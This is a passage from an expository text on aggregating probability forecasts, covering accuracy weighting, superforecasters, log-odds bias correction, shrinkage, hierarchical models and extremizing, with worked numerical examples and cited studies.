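About 60% of the gain came from dropping people and the rest from weighting those who remained. The last row is puzzling because weights in simple proportion to people's scores barely move an average. The weights in this comparison were presumably much steeper, so the result is little evidence about how well milder ones work.

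When Budescu and Chen replaced the real forecasts with random numbers that had the same mean and spread on each question, contribution weighting no longer helped. The method therefore detects something that lasts from question to question, but it is less clear that this is knowledge. Only 18% of the events happened, and someone who had said 18% every time would have scored 0.148, better than the simple average of the crowd. Some of the forecasters the method identified as experts may have habitually given low probabilities in a crowd that gave high ones. Giving them more weight would still be useful, but an analyst could get the same benefit by lowering the average.

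A stricter test used 90 new events and based the weights only on questions that had already resolved. Contribution weighting beat the simple average on 71 of the events and lowered the Brier score from 0.164 to 0.121. When Budescu and Chen computed separate weights for each subject, contribution weighting did worse than the simple average on economic questions, with a Brier score of 0.214 against 0.163. There were only 16 economic questions, and on average about ten people had positive weights.

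They also tried the method on American football forecasts from 93 fans over the 2007 season. They created 31 artificial experts by capping every error in some fans' forecasts at 15 points. By the third week, the method had identified all 31 and given them about 90% of the weight. Among the real fans alone, however, weighting was 2% worse than equal averaging. The method quickly identifies forecasters who are much better than the others, if there are any.

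### Weights from past accuracy

A more direct scheme starts from each person's own Brier score. In their analysis of the Good Judgment Project data, Satopää and colleagues define a person's accuracy as one minus their average Brier score and make the weight proportional to

accuracyᵛ × updatingᵘ

where "updating" is how often the person revised their forecast on the current question, relative to the most frequent reviser. The powers v and u lie between 0 and 1, and the researchers fit them to resolved questions. A power of 0 ignores the factor and a power of 1 uses it in full.

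Suppose three people forecast 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6, their past accuracy is 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, and they update equally often. With v = 1, their weights are 0.375, 0.333 and 0.292, so the weighted average is 0.708, compared with a simple average of 0.700. The three differ greatly in skill, since the third person's Brier score of 0.3 is worse than that of someone who always says 50%. But if the true probability is 0.75, weighting lowers the expected Brier score by only 0.0008. Updating can affect the weights much more, because a person who revised ten times can get up to ten times the weight of one who revised once.

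Steeper weights would have a larger effect. Raising accuracy to the fifth power gives 0.739, and the tenth power gives 0.766. But the result will stay between 0.6 and 0.8 whatever the power, because a weighted average with positive weights always lies between the lowest and highest forecasts. If all three people share an optimistic bias and the right probability is 0.55, even the best possible weights leave the forecast at least five percentage points too high. Weighting by accuracy slightly increases the error here, because the person with the best record gave the highest forecast.

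Giving less biased forecasters more weight can still reduce bias. Satopää and colleagues found that weighting reduced bias somewhat, but when they also recalibrated the average, nearly all the reduction came from recalibration.

### Superforecasters

The most extreme way to weight forecasters is to leave most of them out. Colson and Cooke describe the Good Judgment Project's selection of superforecasters as giving zero weight to 98% of its participants. Such a selection makes sense only if the best forecasters one year are still among the best the next.

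Forecasters who were accurate in one year of the Good Judgment Project were mostly accurate the next. Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* (2016), citing Philip Tetlock's book on the project, reports that individual accuracy had a correlation of 0.65 from one year to the next, and that about 70% of superforecasters kept that status in the second year. *Identifying and Cultivating Superforecasters as a Method of Improving Probabilistic Predictions*, by Mellers et al., reports that superforecasters remained highly accurate two years in a row, whereas they would have fallen back towards the average if their first-year results had been pure luck. AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project* notes that they did drift back somewhat.

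A correlation of 0.65 means that someone two standard deviations better than average in one year should expect to be about 1.3 standard deviations better in the next. If accuracy follows a bell curve, only about 27% of the top 2% would then be in the top 2% again, far fewer than 70%. Part of the difference may come from the project putting the best forecasters in elite teams. Members of these teams shared news and questioned one another more than members of other groups did, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Superforecasters*. Mellers et al. conclude that superforecasters are "partly discovered and partly created". The record shows that picking the best forecasters and having them work together is effective, but it overstates how well an analyst would do by picking them without changing how they work.

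Selecting forecasters also removes most of the differences between them that weights could use. Satopää and colleagues found that simple averaging did about as well as more elaborate methods among the superforecasters, except shortly before questions resolved.

### Newcomers and easy questions

Every weighting scheme needs a rule for people who have no record. Cooke's panels don't need one because they test everyone first, which is feasible for 20 experts but not for thousands of volunteers. Budescu and Chen left out anyone with fewer than ten answers, about two-thirds of their participants. Satopää and colleagues give newcomers an accuracy of 0.75, which is what a person would get by always saying 50%. Anyone with a worse record could therefore gain weight by starting again under a new name. Analysts can also measure traits such as numeracy or performance on reasoning tests before a person's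 first question resolves. *Forecasting forecaster accuracy* (2021) compares such traits with past performance as predictors of accuracy.

A record can also mislead because people choose their questions. Suppose Ann forecasts only events with a true probability of 5% and always says 15%, while Bob forecasts only events with a true probability of 50% and always says 50%. Ann's expected accuracy is 0.94 and Bob's is 0.75, so Ann gets more weight even though her forecasts are always ten percentage points too high and Bob's are always the right probability.

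The remedy is to compare people on the same questions. Cooke's method gives everyone the same test, while contribution weighting compares each person with the crowd on the questions they answered. Under contribution weighting, though, people who stick to easy questions have little chance to earn credit. Timing can also make comparisons unfair, because a forecast made the day before a question closes is usually much easier than one made months earlier. Volunteers on Budescu and Chen's website typically answered about a fifth of the way through the period a question was open, but someone who habitually waited for news would have looked more skilled than they were.

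## The case for correcting each forecaster before averaging

Cooke's method gives very little weight to an expert whose estimates are always a fifth too high. A simpler remedy is to keep the expert and divide the estimates by 1.2. Statisticians who favour this approach treat a forecast as evidence that the analyst has to interpret, like a reading from a bathroom scale that always shows two kilograms too much. When a known optimist says 60%, the event is probably less likely than that, and the analyst can tell roughly how much less from the optimist's record. The analyst corrects everyone's forecasts in this way and then averages them.

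Correction can also produce probabilities that weighting cannot. In the earlier example, three people said 80%, 70% and 60% when the right probability was 55%, and no weights could bring the average below 60%. If their records show that all three are too high by 0.61 in log odds, their corrected forecasts are 68%, 56% and 45%, which have a log-odds average of 57%.

### Forecasts as evidence

This view comes from Bayesian statistics, in which a person starts with a prior probability and revises it as evidence arrives. Winkler (1968), in *The Consensus of Subjective Probability Distributions*, considered a decision maker who knows little about a quantity and asks several experts for their judgments. Morris (1974), in *Decision Analysis Expert Use*, presented what he described as the first theory of consulting experts that was fully consistent with the Bayesian view of probability. *Methods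 for Combining Experts' Probability Assessments* reviews what statisticians now call the supra-Bayesian approach, in which the decision maker starts with a prior and updates it by Bayes' rule, treating the experts' opinions as data.

For a yes-or-no event, the rule is

odds after hearing "60%" = odds before × P(forecaster says 60% if the event will happen) / P(forecaster says 60% if it won't)

Suppose a forecaster has answered 300 questions, and 100 of the events happened. The forecaster said 60% on 100 of the questions, of which 45 happened and 55 did not. The forecaster therefore said 60% for 45% of the events that happened and 27.5% of those that didn't, a ratio of 1.64. Before the forecast, the odds of an event were 100 to 200, or 0.5. Multiplying these odds by the ratio gives 0.82, which is a probability of 45%. The forecaster evidently knew something, since the probability rose from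 33% to 45%, but taking the 60% literally would have overestimated the event's probability.

Much of the early debate was about whether the decision maker could avoid this interpretive work. For a quantity such as next year's oil price, *Combining Expert Judgments* proves that the decision maker should multiply a calibrated expert's probability distribution by their own prior. If the decision maker expects $70 give or take $10, the expert says $80 give or take $5, and both distributions are bell curves, their product is centred on $78. But *Calibration and the Aggregation of Probabilities* points out that this rule does not allow for overlap between what the decision maker and the expert know. If both have read the same report, multiplying counts it twice, so the decision maker still has to calibrate the expert's information. *Calibration and the Expert Problem* suggests that calibration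 is a useful concept only relative to a particular decision maker, presumably because what a forecast adds depends on what the listener already believes.

Lindley, Tversky and Brown (1978), in *On the Reconciliation of Probability Assessments*, compared the human mind to a measuring instrument and the analyst to a surveyor who has to reconcile imperfect readings. They imagined a meteorologist who gives a 2/3 probability of rain on days when it rains only half the time. They thought these forecasts were still informative and that a user only had to remember that this person's 2/3 "actually means 1/2". In log odds, the forecast is too high by 0.69.

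### A straight line in log odds

The 300-question example needed a separate count for forecasts of exactly 60%. Few people forecast often enough for that, so analysts usually fit one curve to all of a person's forecasts. The most common choice is a straight line in log odds:

corrected log odds = τ + γ × stated log odds

The intercept τ removes optimism or pessimism by shifting every forecast by the same amount. A slope γ below 1 removes overconfidence by pulling forecasts towards the middle, and a slope above 1 removes underconfidence. With τ = 0 and γ = 1, the forecasts stay the same. Psychologists call this the linear-in-log-odds function, and machine-learning researchers call the procedure Platt scaling.

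| Stated | Optimist (τ = −0.61, γ = 1) | Overconfident (τ = 0, γ = 0.63) | Both (τ = −0.4, γ = 0.7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 6% | 20% | 13% |
| 30% | 19% | 37% | 27% |
| 60% | 45% | 56% | 47% |
| 90% | 83% | 80% | 76% |

In the last column, the correction raises forecasts below 21% and lowers those above it, instead of switching direction at 50%. An analyst who plots this person's record might notice only that the low forecasts are too low and conclude that the person is a pessimist.

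The slope also works as a weight. Someone whose forecasts are unrelated to the outcomes gets a slope of zero, so their corrected forecast is always the overall frequency of the events, and their opinions no longer affect the average. The second rain forecaster in Cooke's example, who put every dry day below 50% and every wet day above it, gets a very steep slope, so the analyst keeps information that Cooke's weights would discard.

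If every forecaster has the same τ and γ, correcting before or after averaging the log odds gives the same result, because the mean of τ + γxᵢ is τ + γ times the mean of the xᵢ. The case for separate corrections therefore depends on how much τ and γ differ between forecasters. Correcting a single forecaster also does not replace combining several. *Two Heads Are Better Than One* (2026) fitted an intercept and a slope to each of several weaker AI models, and in most of 16 comparisons the best corrected model was still less accurate than the best combination of two models.

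### Fitting the line to a short record

Analysts usually find τ and γ by maximum likelihood, which means choosing the values that make the actual outcomes as probable as possible. Let xⱼ be the log odds that the forecaster stated on question j, and let yⱼ be 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. The corrected probability is

pⱼ = 1 / (1 + e^(−τ − γxⱼ))

and the analyst looks for the τ and γ that maximise

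Σⱼ [yⱼ ln pⱼ + (1 − yⱼ) ln(1 − pⱼ)]

This is ordinary logistic regression, and any statistics program can do it.

Suppose a forecaster has said 80% ten times and 20% ten times, and six of the first ten events happened and three of the other ten. The best-fitting line turns 80% into 60% and 20% into 30%, with τ = −0.22 and γ = 0.45. This forecaster seems somewhat optimistic and very overconfident. But if one more of the 80% events had happened, the fit would have been τ = 0 and γ = 0.61, which shows no optimism. The standard errors are 0.47 for τ and 0.34 for γ, so the record is compatible even with perfect calibration.

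Shorter records can give absurd results. Suppose a perfectly calibrated person answers five questions, saying 80% to some and 20% to others. There is a 33% chance that the outcome they thought likelier happens on all five. The maximum-likelihood slope is then infinite, and correcting with it would turn every later forecast into 0% or 100%.

The intercept alone is easier to estimate, but a few outcomes still provide little information about it. A question with corrected probability p contributes p(1 − p) units of statistical information about τ, which peaks at 1/4 when p is 0.5. After m questions with p = 0.5, the total is m/4 and the standard error is 2/√m. That is 1.0 after 4 questions, 0.5 after 16 and 0.2 after 100. After 16 such questions, about a third of unbiased forecasters would appear to be biased by more than 0.5 in one direction or the other. Correcting for an apparent bias of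 0.5 would turn a sound forecast of 60% into 48% or 71%.

### Shrinkage

An analyst with a short record can apply only part of the correction. Let b be a forecaster's true optimism in log odds, and suppose for now that the group as a whole is unbiased, so that b has mean zero and variance β² across people. The raw estimate r from the record equals b plus an error with variance 4/m. If the analyst subtracts a fraction k of r, the expected squared error of the correction is

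(1 − k)²β² + k²(4/m)

The first term is the bias that remains because the analyst corrected too little, and the second is the luck that came in with the record. Setting the derivative with respect to k to zero gives

k = β² / (β² + 4/m)

Statisticians call this shrinkage, because it pulls an estimate based on few data towards the group's average. Suppose β is 0.6 and a forecaster's record shows a raw optimism of 0.8.

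| Resolved questions | Standard error | Fraction k | Amount to subtract | A stated 60% becomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.0 | 0.26 | 0.21 | 55% |
| 16 | 0.5 | 0.59 | 0.47 | 48% |
| 100 | 0.2 | 0.90 | 0.72 | 42% |

Subtracting the full 0.8 would give 40% in every row. In a group like this one, the expected squared error from individual bias is 0.36 if the analyst corrects nobody. After four questions, the full raw correction raises it to 1.00, while the shrunken correction lowers it to 0.26. After 16 questions, the error is 0.25 with the full correction and 0.15 with the shrunken one, and after 100 it is about 0.04 with either. With the right β, shrinkage is better on average than either full correction or none. The full correction beats no correction only after about 11 questions.

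The idea comes from James–Stein estimation, developed in the 1950s and 60s. When estimating three or more separate quantities, pulling all the estimates towards a common point can lower their total squared error, even if the quantities are unrelated. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) uses the same formula for a different purpose. It averages the log odds of several forecasts that an AI system made of the same event, then pulls the result towards a market price or a base rate. The more the forecasts disagree, the stronger the pull.

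### Estimating everyone's bias together

The shrinkage formula needs a value for β and assumes an unbiased group. A hierarchical model estimates both the group's bias and the spread of biases from the data, together with each person's correction. Its simplest version has three lines:

log odds of the event, given person i's forecast = τᵢ + γᵢ × (person i's stated log odds)

τᵢ ~ normal, with mean τ̄ and variance β²

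γᵢ ~ normal, with mean γ̄ and variance ω²

τ̄ and γ̄ describe the group's typical correction, and β and ω describe how much people differ from it. The analyst gives these four numbers broad prior distributions and uses a computer to search for combinations of all the unknowns that fit the record. The longer a person's record, the closer their correction ends up to their own best-fitting line rather than the group's.

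We estimate β by comparing the variance of forecasters' apparent biases with the variance that luck alone would produce. Suppose many forecasters have each answered 16 questions, with no questions in common, and their raw intercepts have a variance of 0.61. Luck alone would give 4/16, or 0.25. The remaining 0.36 reflects real differences, so β is 0.36/0.61, or about 0.6. If the variance had been only 0.25, the estimate of β would be zero, and everyone would get the same correction.

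This approach extends naturally to newcomers with no record, who get the group's average correction. If the group is too optimistic by 0.4 on average, a newcomer's 60% becomes 50%. For someone with 16 answers and a raw optimism of 1.2, which is 0.8 above the group's average, the model subtracts the group's 0.4 plus 59% of the extra 0.8. The total correction is 0.87, so that person's 60% becomes 39%.

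A carelessly built hierarchical model can greatly understate the uncertainty in the group's average bias. Suppose a hundred people answer the same 20 questions. Software that treats the 2,000 answers as independent will give a standard error of about 0.045 for the shared bias. The true figure is about 0.45, because all hundred records depend on the same 20 outcomes. An analyst can avoid this error by treating the question as the unit of data, for instance by resampling whole questions to see how much the estimates vary.

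It is much easier to see how forecasters differ from one another when they answer the same questions. If Ann's log odds are usually 0.8 above the panel's average on those questions, her individual bias is probably about 0.8, whatever the outcomes. The error in this comparison comes from noise in her forecasts, not from luck in the outcomes. With the illustrative noise of σ = 0.8 from the first section, the standard error is 0.8/√m, which is 0.4 after four questions instead of 1.0. The analyst can then subtract 69% of the difference instead of 26%.

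If the same people answer every question, correcting each forecaster's bias relative to the panel does not change the average, because those biases add up to zero. The correction changes the combined forecast only when different people answer different questions, as in tournaments where volunteers choose what to forecast. It also cannot remove bias that the whole panel shares, which can be measured only by comparing forecasts with outcomes. Finally, it assumes that a person's bias lasts from one set of questions to the next, which researchers have tested on tournament data.

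### Correction and overlap in one model

Kahn (2004), in *A Generative Bayesian Model for Aggregating Experts' Probabilities*, builds the correction from the Bayesian end. Kahn models the forecasts that an expert tends to give before events that happen and before events that don't, and works backwards from a forecast to the probability. Let x₀ be the log odds of the base rate. The expert's stated log odds follow a bell curve with mean μ₁ if the event will happen and mean μ₀ if it won't, with the same standard deviation s in both cases. Kahn defines the expert's bias as

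b = (μ₁ + μ₀)/2 − x₀

and a calibration coefficient as

κ = (μ₁ − μ₀)/s²

Bayes' rule then turns a stated log odds of x into

corrected log odds = κ(x − b) + (1 − κ)x₀

This is again a straight line in log odds, with slope κ. But overconfidence now means forecasts that are too far from the base rate, instead of too far from 50% as in the version without x₀.

Suppose 20% of the events happen, so x₀ is −1.39. An expert's log odds average +1 for events that happen and −2 for those that don't, with a standard deviation of 2 in both cases. The bias is −0.5 + 1.39 = 0.89, and κ is 3/4. When this expert says 60%, the corrected probability is 33%. A forecast of 38% adds no information, since the formula corrects it to the base rate of 20%.

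With several experts, the model also accounts for how much their forecasts overlap. If N experts are equally good and any two have forecasts with correlation ρ once the outcome is given, each corrected forecast gets a weight of

κ / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

The formula averages the experts' forecasts when ρ is 1, because they all have the same evidence, and adds up their evidence when ρ is 0, because each expert's evidence is independent. Suppose two experts give probabilities of 70% and 80% for an event with a base rate of 50%, and κ is 0.9. If their correlation is 0.95, the combined probability is 74%. If they are uncorrelated, it is 88%, which is higher than either forecast. However many experts there are, together they never provide more evidence than 1/ρ independent experts would. With a correlation of 0.5, even thousands of experts provide no more evidence than two independent ones.

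Kahn argues that a decision maker with few data can fill in such numbers by judgment, and that it is easier to say how accurate one expert is relative to another than to say how accurate either is. The tests, however, used plenty of data. In simulations with up to ten experts and 500 cases, half of them for fitting, Kahn's model and ordinary logistic regression scored best, about equally well. Simple averages scored clearly worse when the correlation between experts was 0 or 0.2 but caught up at 0.5. The simulated forecasts followed the bell curves that the model assumes, which favoured it. On two medical data sets, in which the "experts" were single measurements from patients, the model was not always the best method. It is mainly useful for showing which features of a panel matter. Human forecasters read the same news, so their correlation is probably much closer to 0.5, where the simple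 average did well, than to 0.

### Forecasters who rarely update

Tournament data are also complicated by timing, because people answer at different times and most never return to a question. Satopää, Jensen and colleagues (2014), in *Probability Aggregation in Time-Series*, analysed 2,365 forecasters who answered 166 yes-or-no questions between September 2011 and May 2013. A question stayed open for 106 days on average, but the median forecaster made only one forecast on it. Forecasters also rated their own expertise on each question from 1 to 5.

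In their model, every question has a hidden value for each day, which is the log odds that someone with the crowd's information ought to state. The model has two equations:

stated log odds = b × today's hidden value + noise

today's hidden value = c × yesterday's hidden value + change

The multiplier b is the same for everyone at a given level of self-rated expertise. A b above 1 means overconfidence, and one below 1 means underconfidence. The correction divides by b, so if b is 0.5, a stated 60% becomes 69%. The multiplier c differs between questions and lets the probability drift towards 0% or 100% as the deadline nears. The model can also carry its estimate across days when nobody forecasts.

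The scale of b cannot be estimated from the forecasts alone, because doubling every b and halving every hidden value would fit them equally well. So Satopää and colleagues set b to 1 for one expertise group, estimated everything else, and then rescaled the results to get the best score on resolved questions. They thus used the forecasts to compare the groups' biases and the outcomes to estimate the bias the groups shared.

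They tested the method by fitting it to nine-tenths of the questions and forecasting the rest, and repeated this ten times. The table shows Brier scores with every question weighted equally.

| Method | All questions | Open up to 30 days | 31–59 days | 60 days or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model with bias correction | 0.082 | 0.055 | 0.105 | 0.085 |
| Same model, no correction | 0.089 | 0.064 | 0.106 | 0.092 |
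| Smoothed log-odds average with a multiplier for each expertise group | 0.090 | 0.064 | 0.120 | 0.090 |
| Smoothed average of probabilities | 0.102 | 0.080 | 0.123 | 0.103 |

The correction lowered the score by about 8% compared with the same model without it, and the uncorrected forecasts were strongly underconfident. Moving from the smoothed average of probabilities to the uncorrected model made a larger difference, of about 13%. Scores varied widely between questions, so a gap of 0.007 over 166 questions is moderate evidence at best. The method also treats temporary optimism as noise and has no intercept to correct lasting optimism, so it tests only half of the linear-in-log-odds correction.

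All five expertise groups were underconfident, and the people who rated themselves most expert were the least underconfident. Satopää and colleagues attribute this to partial information, which makes a group's average too cautious even if its members are well calibrated, as in the example of the two coin tosses. People who know more about a subject are missing less information, so their average is less cautious. The finding is about groups and does not show that individuals are underconfident.

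The paper also describes a version of the model with a separate bias for each person, drawn from a bell curve centered on the bias of that person's expertise group. Satopää and colleagues had more than two thousand forecasters, but they did not run this version and used five expertise groups instead. Most people had given a single forecast per question, which made individual biases very hard to estimate, and it was unclear how to check the estimates.

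### Economic surveys

Economists make the same argument about forecasts of quantities, where a bias is an average error in percentage points. Issler and Lima (2009), in *A panel data approach to economic forecasting*, proposed the bias-corrected average forecast. It assumes that each forecaster's number is the best possible forecast plus a personal bias and noise. Averaging removes the noise, and the analyst then subtracts the average bias, estimated from past errors. They showed that as the number of forecasters and past outcomes grows, the mean squared error of the result approaches that of the best possible forecast. They also developed a test for whether the average bias is zero, in which case the average needs no correction.

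In *Applying a Microfounded-Forecasting Approach to Predict Brazilian Inflation*, Gaglianone, Issler and Matos (2016) used two surveys with opposite biases. A monthly survey of about 1,450 consumers overpredicted inflation by 2.01 percentage points on average, while professional forecasters underpredicted it by 0.68. With biases of that size, an average of 8.5% among consumers and one of 5.8% among professionals would both point to inflation of about 6.5%. They also allowed for a slope, so that a forecaster's number is

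kᵢ + sᵢ × (best possible forecast) + noise

and the corrected forecast is the survey average minus the mean of the kᵢ, divided by the mean of the sᵢ. On later data that they had not used for fitting, subtracting the bias beat the plain average, and correcting both intercept and slope did better still.

Gaglianone and colleagues don't estimate individual values of kᵢ or sᵢ, since they need only the means. If the panel is stable, this doesn't change the result, because subtracting each forecaster's bias and then averaging gives the same number as averaging and then subtracting the mean bias.

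Correcting each forecaster before averaging is no longer equivalent to correcting the average when the panel's membership changes. Suppose three economists have biases of +1, 0 and −1 percentage points. Their average is unbiased, but if the pessimist stops answering, the average of the other two is half a point too high. Correcting each economist separately would prevent this error, but correcting the average would not, because its past bias was zero. *Forecast Combination With Entry and Exit of Experts* (Capistrán and Timmermann, 2008) shows that this is a real problem in the Survey of Professional Forecasters, whose members often leave and return.

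Their own solution, however, was to correct the average:

corrected forecast = a + c × survey average

The intercept a and slope c come from a regression of past outcomes on past averages. The slope is useful even without any lasting bias. If each of N forecasts contains independent noise with the same variance as the predictable part of the outcome, the best c is N/(N + 1), which is 0.8 for four forecasters and about 0.95 for twenty. In most of their simulations, correcting the average with a and c did better than estimating a weight for each forecaster. They then tried the methods on 14 US economic series. Most methods did worse than the simple average, but the corrected average beat it for about half of the series, especially when they used a statistical test to decide whether the past bias was large enough to be worth correcting. The gains came where the simple average had a clear bias.

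### Weather and hurricanes

Computer models of the atmosphere are much better suited to individual correction than people are, because they build up a record faster than any economist or tournament volunteer. A model can forecast tomorrow's temperature for the same city every day, and the outcome is known a day later. If its daily errors vary by about 2 degrees, a month of forecasts is enough to estimate its average error to within about 0.4 degrees, or somewhat less precisely if errors on successive days are related.

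Meteorologists often correct each model by regression on its recent forecasts and then combine the corrected ones. One method for this is Bayesian model averaging, which *Quantitative Methods in Finance* (2026) describes. It starts from the idea that one model in the set will be best on any occasion, but nobody knows in advance which. The combined probability distribution for the outcome y is

p(y) = Σₖ wₖ gₖ(y | fₖ)

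where fₖ is model k's bias-corrected forecast, gₖ is the spread of outcomes to expect if that model is the best one, and wₖ is the probability that it is.

Suppose one model has been running 3 degrees too warm and now forecasts 21 degrees, while another has been running 1 degree too cold and forecasts 16. Correcting these biases gives forecasts of 18 and 17. The simple average falls from 18.5 to 17.5, and the gap between the models shrinks from 5 degrees to 1. Without the correction, a forecaster might mistake the models' constant biases for real uncertainty about tomorrow's weather.

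The same reasoning applies to forecasts of hurricane track and strength, and the US National Hurricane Center has used both plain averages of several models and a "corrected consensus" that adjusts for each model's errors in past storms. But the records for hurricanes are much shorter. The Atlantic has about 14 named storms in a typical year, and successive forecasts of one storm tend to miss in the same direction, so a season with hundreds of forecasts may provide only a dozen or so independent samples of a model's bias. When engineers upgrade a model, part of its record stops being relevant unless they rerun the new version on old storms.

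## The case for correcting the average instead

Correcting each forecaster separately requires a track record for each, and most people's records are short. Some researchers therefore average the forecasts first and correct only the average. They argue that group averages err in a regular way, usually by staying too close to the middle, and that a single correction fitted to past averages removes much of the error.

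Suppose 500 volunteers each answer four out of a hundred questions, and all the questions are close to 50–50. An estimate of one volunteer's optimism from four outcomes has a standard error of 1.0 in log odds, which makes it nearly useless. But each question has about 20 forecasts, so the analyst can compare a hundred averages with a hundred outcomes and estimate the average's optimism with a standard error of 0.2. The analyst also doesn't need to re-estimate the bias when people join or leave, provided that the newcomers resemble the people they replace.

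The most common correction of this kind is extremizing, which moves a combined forecast away from a reference point, usually 50%, towards 0% or 100%. The usual formula, which seems to date from a 1978 article by Uday Karmarkar, turns an average of p into

pᵃ / (pᵃ + (1 − p)ᵃ)

With a = 2.5, an average of 60% becomes 73% and one of 90% becomes 99.6%. With a below 1, the formula pulls the average towards 50%. The formula multiplies the average's log odds by a, so it is the straight-line correction from the previous section with a slope and no intercept.

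### Why calibrated people have an underconfident average

An average can be badly calibrated even if everyone in the group is perfectly calibrated. In the earlier coin example, half the group sees the first of two tosses and half sees the second. People correctly put the probability of two heads at 50% if they see a head and 0% if they see a tail.

| Result | Average forecast | Both heads? |
|---|---|---|
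| Two heads | 50% | Always |
| One head | 25% | Never |
| No heads | 0% | Never |

Events given an average of 50% therefore always happen, and events given an average of 25% never do. Ranjan and Gneiting proved in 2010 that if several calibrated forecasters sometimes disagree, no weighted average that gives weight to more than one of them is calibrated. In *Combining and Extremizing Real-Valued Forecasts* (2015), Satopää and Ungar extended the proof from probabilities to forecasts of quantities such as economic growth.

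For the core of the proof, let Y be the outcome (1 or 0), let X₁ to Xₙ be calibrated forecasts, and let A be their average. When a calibrated forecaster says 30%, the outcome averages 0.3, so across many questions the mean of XᵢY equals the mean of Xᵢ². Averaging over the n forecasters shows that AY has the same mean as the average of the Xᵢ². If A were calibrated too, the mean of AY would also equal the mean of A². But the square of an average is smaller than the average of the squares unless all the numbers are the same. So if the forecasters disagree, the mean of A² is smaller than the mean of AY, and A cannot be calibrated.

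The same algebra gives the direction of the error. If the analyst regresses the outcomes on the average, the slope is

1 + (mean squared distance of the forecasts from their average) / (variance of the average)

which is always above 1. In the coin example, the two quantities in the fraction are both 1/32, so the slope is 2, and the average should move twice as far from its usual value as it does. Strictly, the average is too close to the base rate, here 25%, and not to 50%, though most studies of extremizing use 50% as the reference point.

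Satopää and Ungar explain the result in terms of how much forecasts vary. A calibrated forecaster who knows more gives forecasts that vary more from question to question, because someone who knows nothing always states the base rate. A combination that used everybody's knowledge would therefore vary at least as much as the most variable forecaster's forecasts. Averages and the median vary less than that. The only exception is a weighted average that puts all its weight on a forecaster who already knows everything the others know.

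The proof assumes that the individuals are calibrated, but many people are overconfident. Overconfidence makes forecasts too extreme, so an average of overconfident forecasts may need less extremizing or none. Baron and colleagues mention finding cases where the best a was below 1, presumably because the original forecasts were much too extreme.

### Noise and missing information

Baron and colleagues first thought that extremizing improves the simple average only because the limits of the probability scale let random error pull that average towards 50%. If so, the median would need no correction, since errors on either side leave the middle forecast where it is. But extremizing the median improved it too.

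Baron and colleagues concluded that forecasters also keep their forecasts closer to 50% because they know they are missing information. Someone whose evidence points to 80% may say 70% to allow for facts they haven't seen. In the paper's model, each person starts near 50% and multiplies the log odds that their evidence suggests by some fraction c. This is sensible for a person forecasting alone and may even make that person well calibrated. But the group as a whole has seen much more than any one member, so its forecast should be less cautious. Multiplying the group's log odds by 1/c undoes the caution. In the example above, c is 0.61 and 1/c is 1.64.

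One multiplier can approximately fix both problems. Baron and colleagues simulated groups whose forecasts combined random error with this kind of caution, using correct probabilities between 50% and 99.5%. Extremizing the simple average by the best factor brought it within half a percentage point of the correct probability in every case.

They then fitted the factor to 80 questions from the first year of the Good Judgment Project, each with two possible answers. On each question, they split forecasters into a more expert half and a less expert half, based on self-rated knowledge.

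| Group and combination | Best factor | Brier score before | Brier score after |
|---|---|---|---|
| More expert, simple average | 2.43 | 0.187 | 0.148 |
| More expert, median | 1.78 | 0.176 | 0.160 |
| Less expert, simple average | 3.08 | 0.196 | 0.139 |
| Less expert, median | 2.34 | 0.184 | 0.153 |

In their model, the extremizing factor for the median reflects only missing information, and the factor for the simple average is larger because it also has to correct for noise. The less expert half of the forecasters needed more extremizing in both cases, which fits the idea that they were missing more information. After extremizing, their simple average scored slightly better than that of the self-rated experts.

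The gains of 9% to 29% are somewhat overstated. Baron and colleagues chose the factors on the same questions they scored, although fitting one number to 80 questions leaves little room for overfitting. They also left out a question they considered misleading, on which the average was on the wrong side of 50%, and extremizing does the most harm on questions like that. The factors are also less precise than they look. The researchers report that each factor had a spread of 0.03 to 0.09 when they dropped one question at a time. With about 80 questions, the standard error is roughly nine times that spread, so the factor of 2.43 is uncertain by about 0.45.

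Extremizing each forecast and then taking the simple average works less well than averaging first and then extremizing. Suppose three people say 90%, 90% and 20%. With a = 2.5, their forecasts become 99.6%, 99.6% and 3%, which average 67%, the same as without extremizing. Averaging first and then extremizing gives 85%. The results differ because extremizing individual forecasts also strengthens those on the wrong side, here the 20%. If the forecasts are averaged as log-odds, the order makes no difference.

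### Three forecasters who all say 70%

The right amount of extremizing depends on how much evidence the forecasters share. Suppose three people all say 70%, and the event had even odds before anyone saw any evidence.

If all three forecasters read the same report, the second and third forecasts add nothing, and the answer is 70%. If each has evidence that is independent of the others' given the outcome, Bayes' rule multiplies their odds. A 70% forecast has odds of 7/3, or 2.33, and 2.33³ is 12.7, a probability of 93%. Here the right factor is 3, the number of forecasters. A factor of √3, from a theoretical result by Neyman and Roughgarden, gives 81%.

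| Evidence or rule | Factor | Combined forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Same evidence | 1 | 70% |
| Extremizing by √3 | 1.73 | 81% |
| Independent evidence | 3 | 93% |

All three forecasts are 70% in each of these cases, so the simple average, the median and any weighted average are 70% too. The analyst cannot find the right answer from the forecasts on this question alone. They also need to know something about where the forecasters got their information, or have a record of how earlier averages turned out.

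### A model of partly overlapping information

*Modeling Probability Forecasts via Information Diversity* (Satopää, Pemantle and Ungar, 2014) models the cases in between. It treats everything that will decide an event as a pool of many tiny pieces of information, some favouring the event and some counting against it. The event happens if the total is positive, so its probability is 50% before anyone knows anything. Each forecaster sees the sum of some of the pieces and works out the probability that the total is positive.

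Scale the pool so that its total has a variance of 1, and let δ be the share of it that a forecaster uses. If that share adds up to X, the unseen rest follows a bell curve with mean zero and variance 1 − δ. The forecast is therefore

p = Φ( X / √(1 − δ) )

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. The inverse of Φ turns a probability into a number on what statisticians call the probit scale. On this scale 50% is 0 and 70% is 0.52, and it behaves much like log odds.

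Now suppose that N forecasters each use a share δ of the pool, and that any two of them have a fraction λ of their information in common. The best combined forecast is the probit average multiplied by

g √( (1 − δ) / (1 − gδ) ), where g = N / (1 + (N − 1)λ)

The number g is like a count of the independent forecasters in the group. It equals N when nobody's information overlaps and 1 when everyone has the same information. The square root adds a further push because the group together leaves less of the pool unseen than any member does. If each of the three people who said 70% has a fifth of all the information, the results are:

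| Information that any two have in common | Factor | Combined forecast |
|---|---|---|
| All | 1 | 70% |
| 80% | 1.18 | 73% |
| 50% | 1.60 | 80% |
| 20% | 2.54 | 91% |
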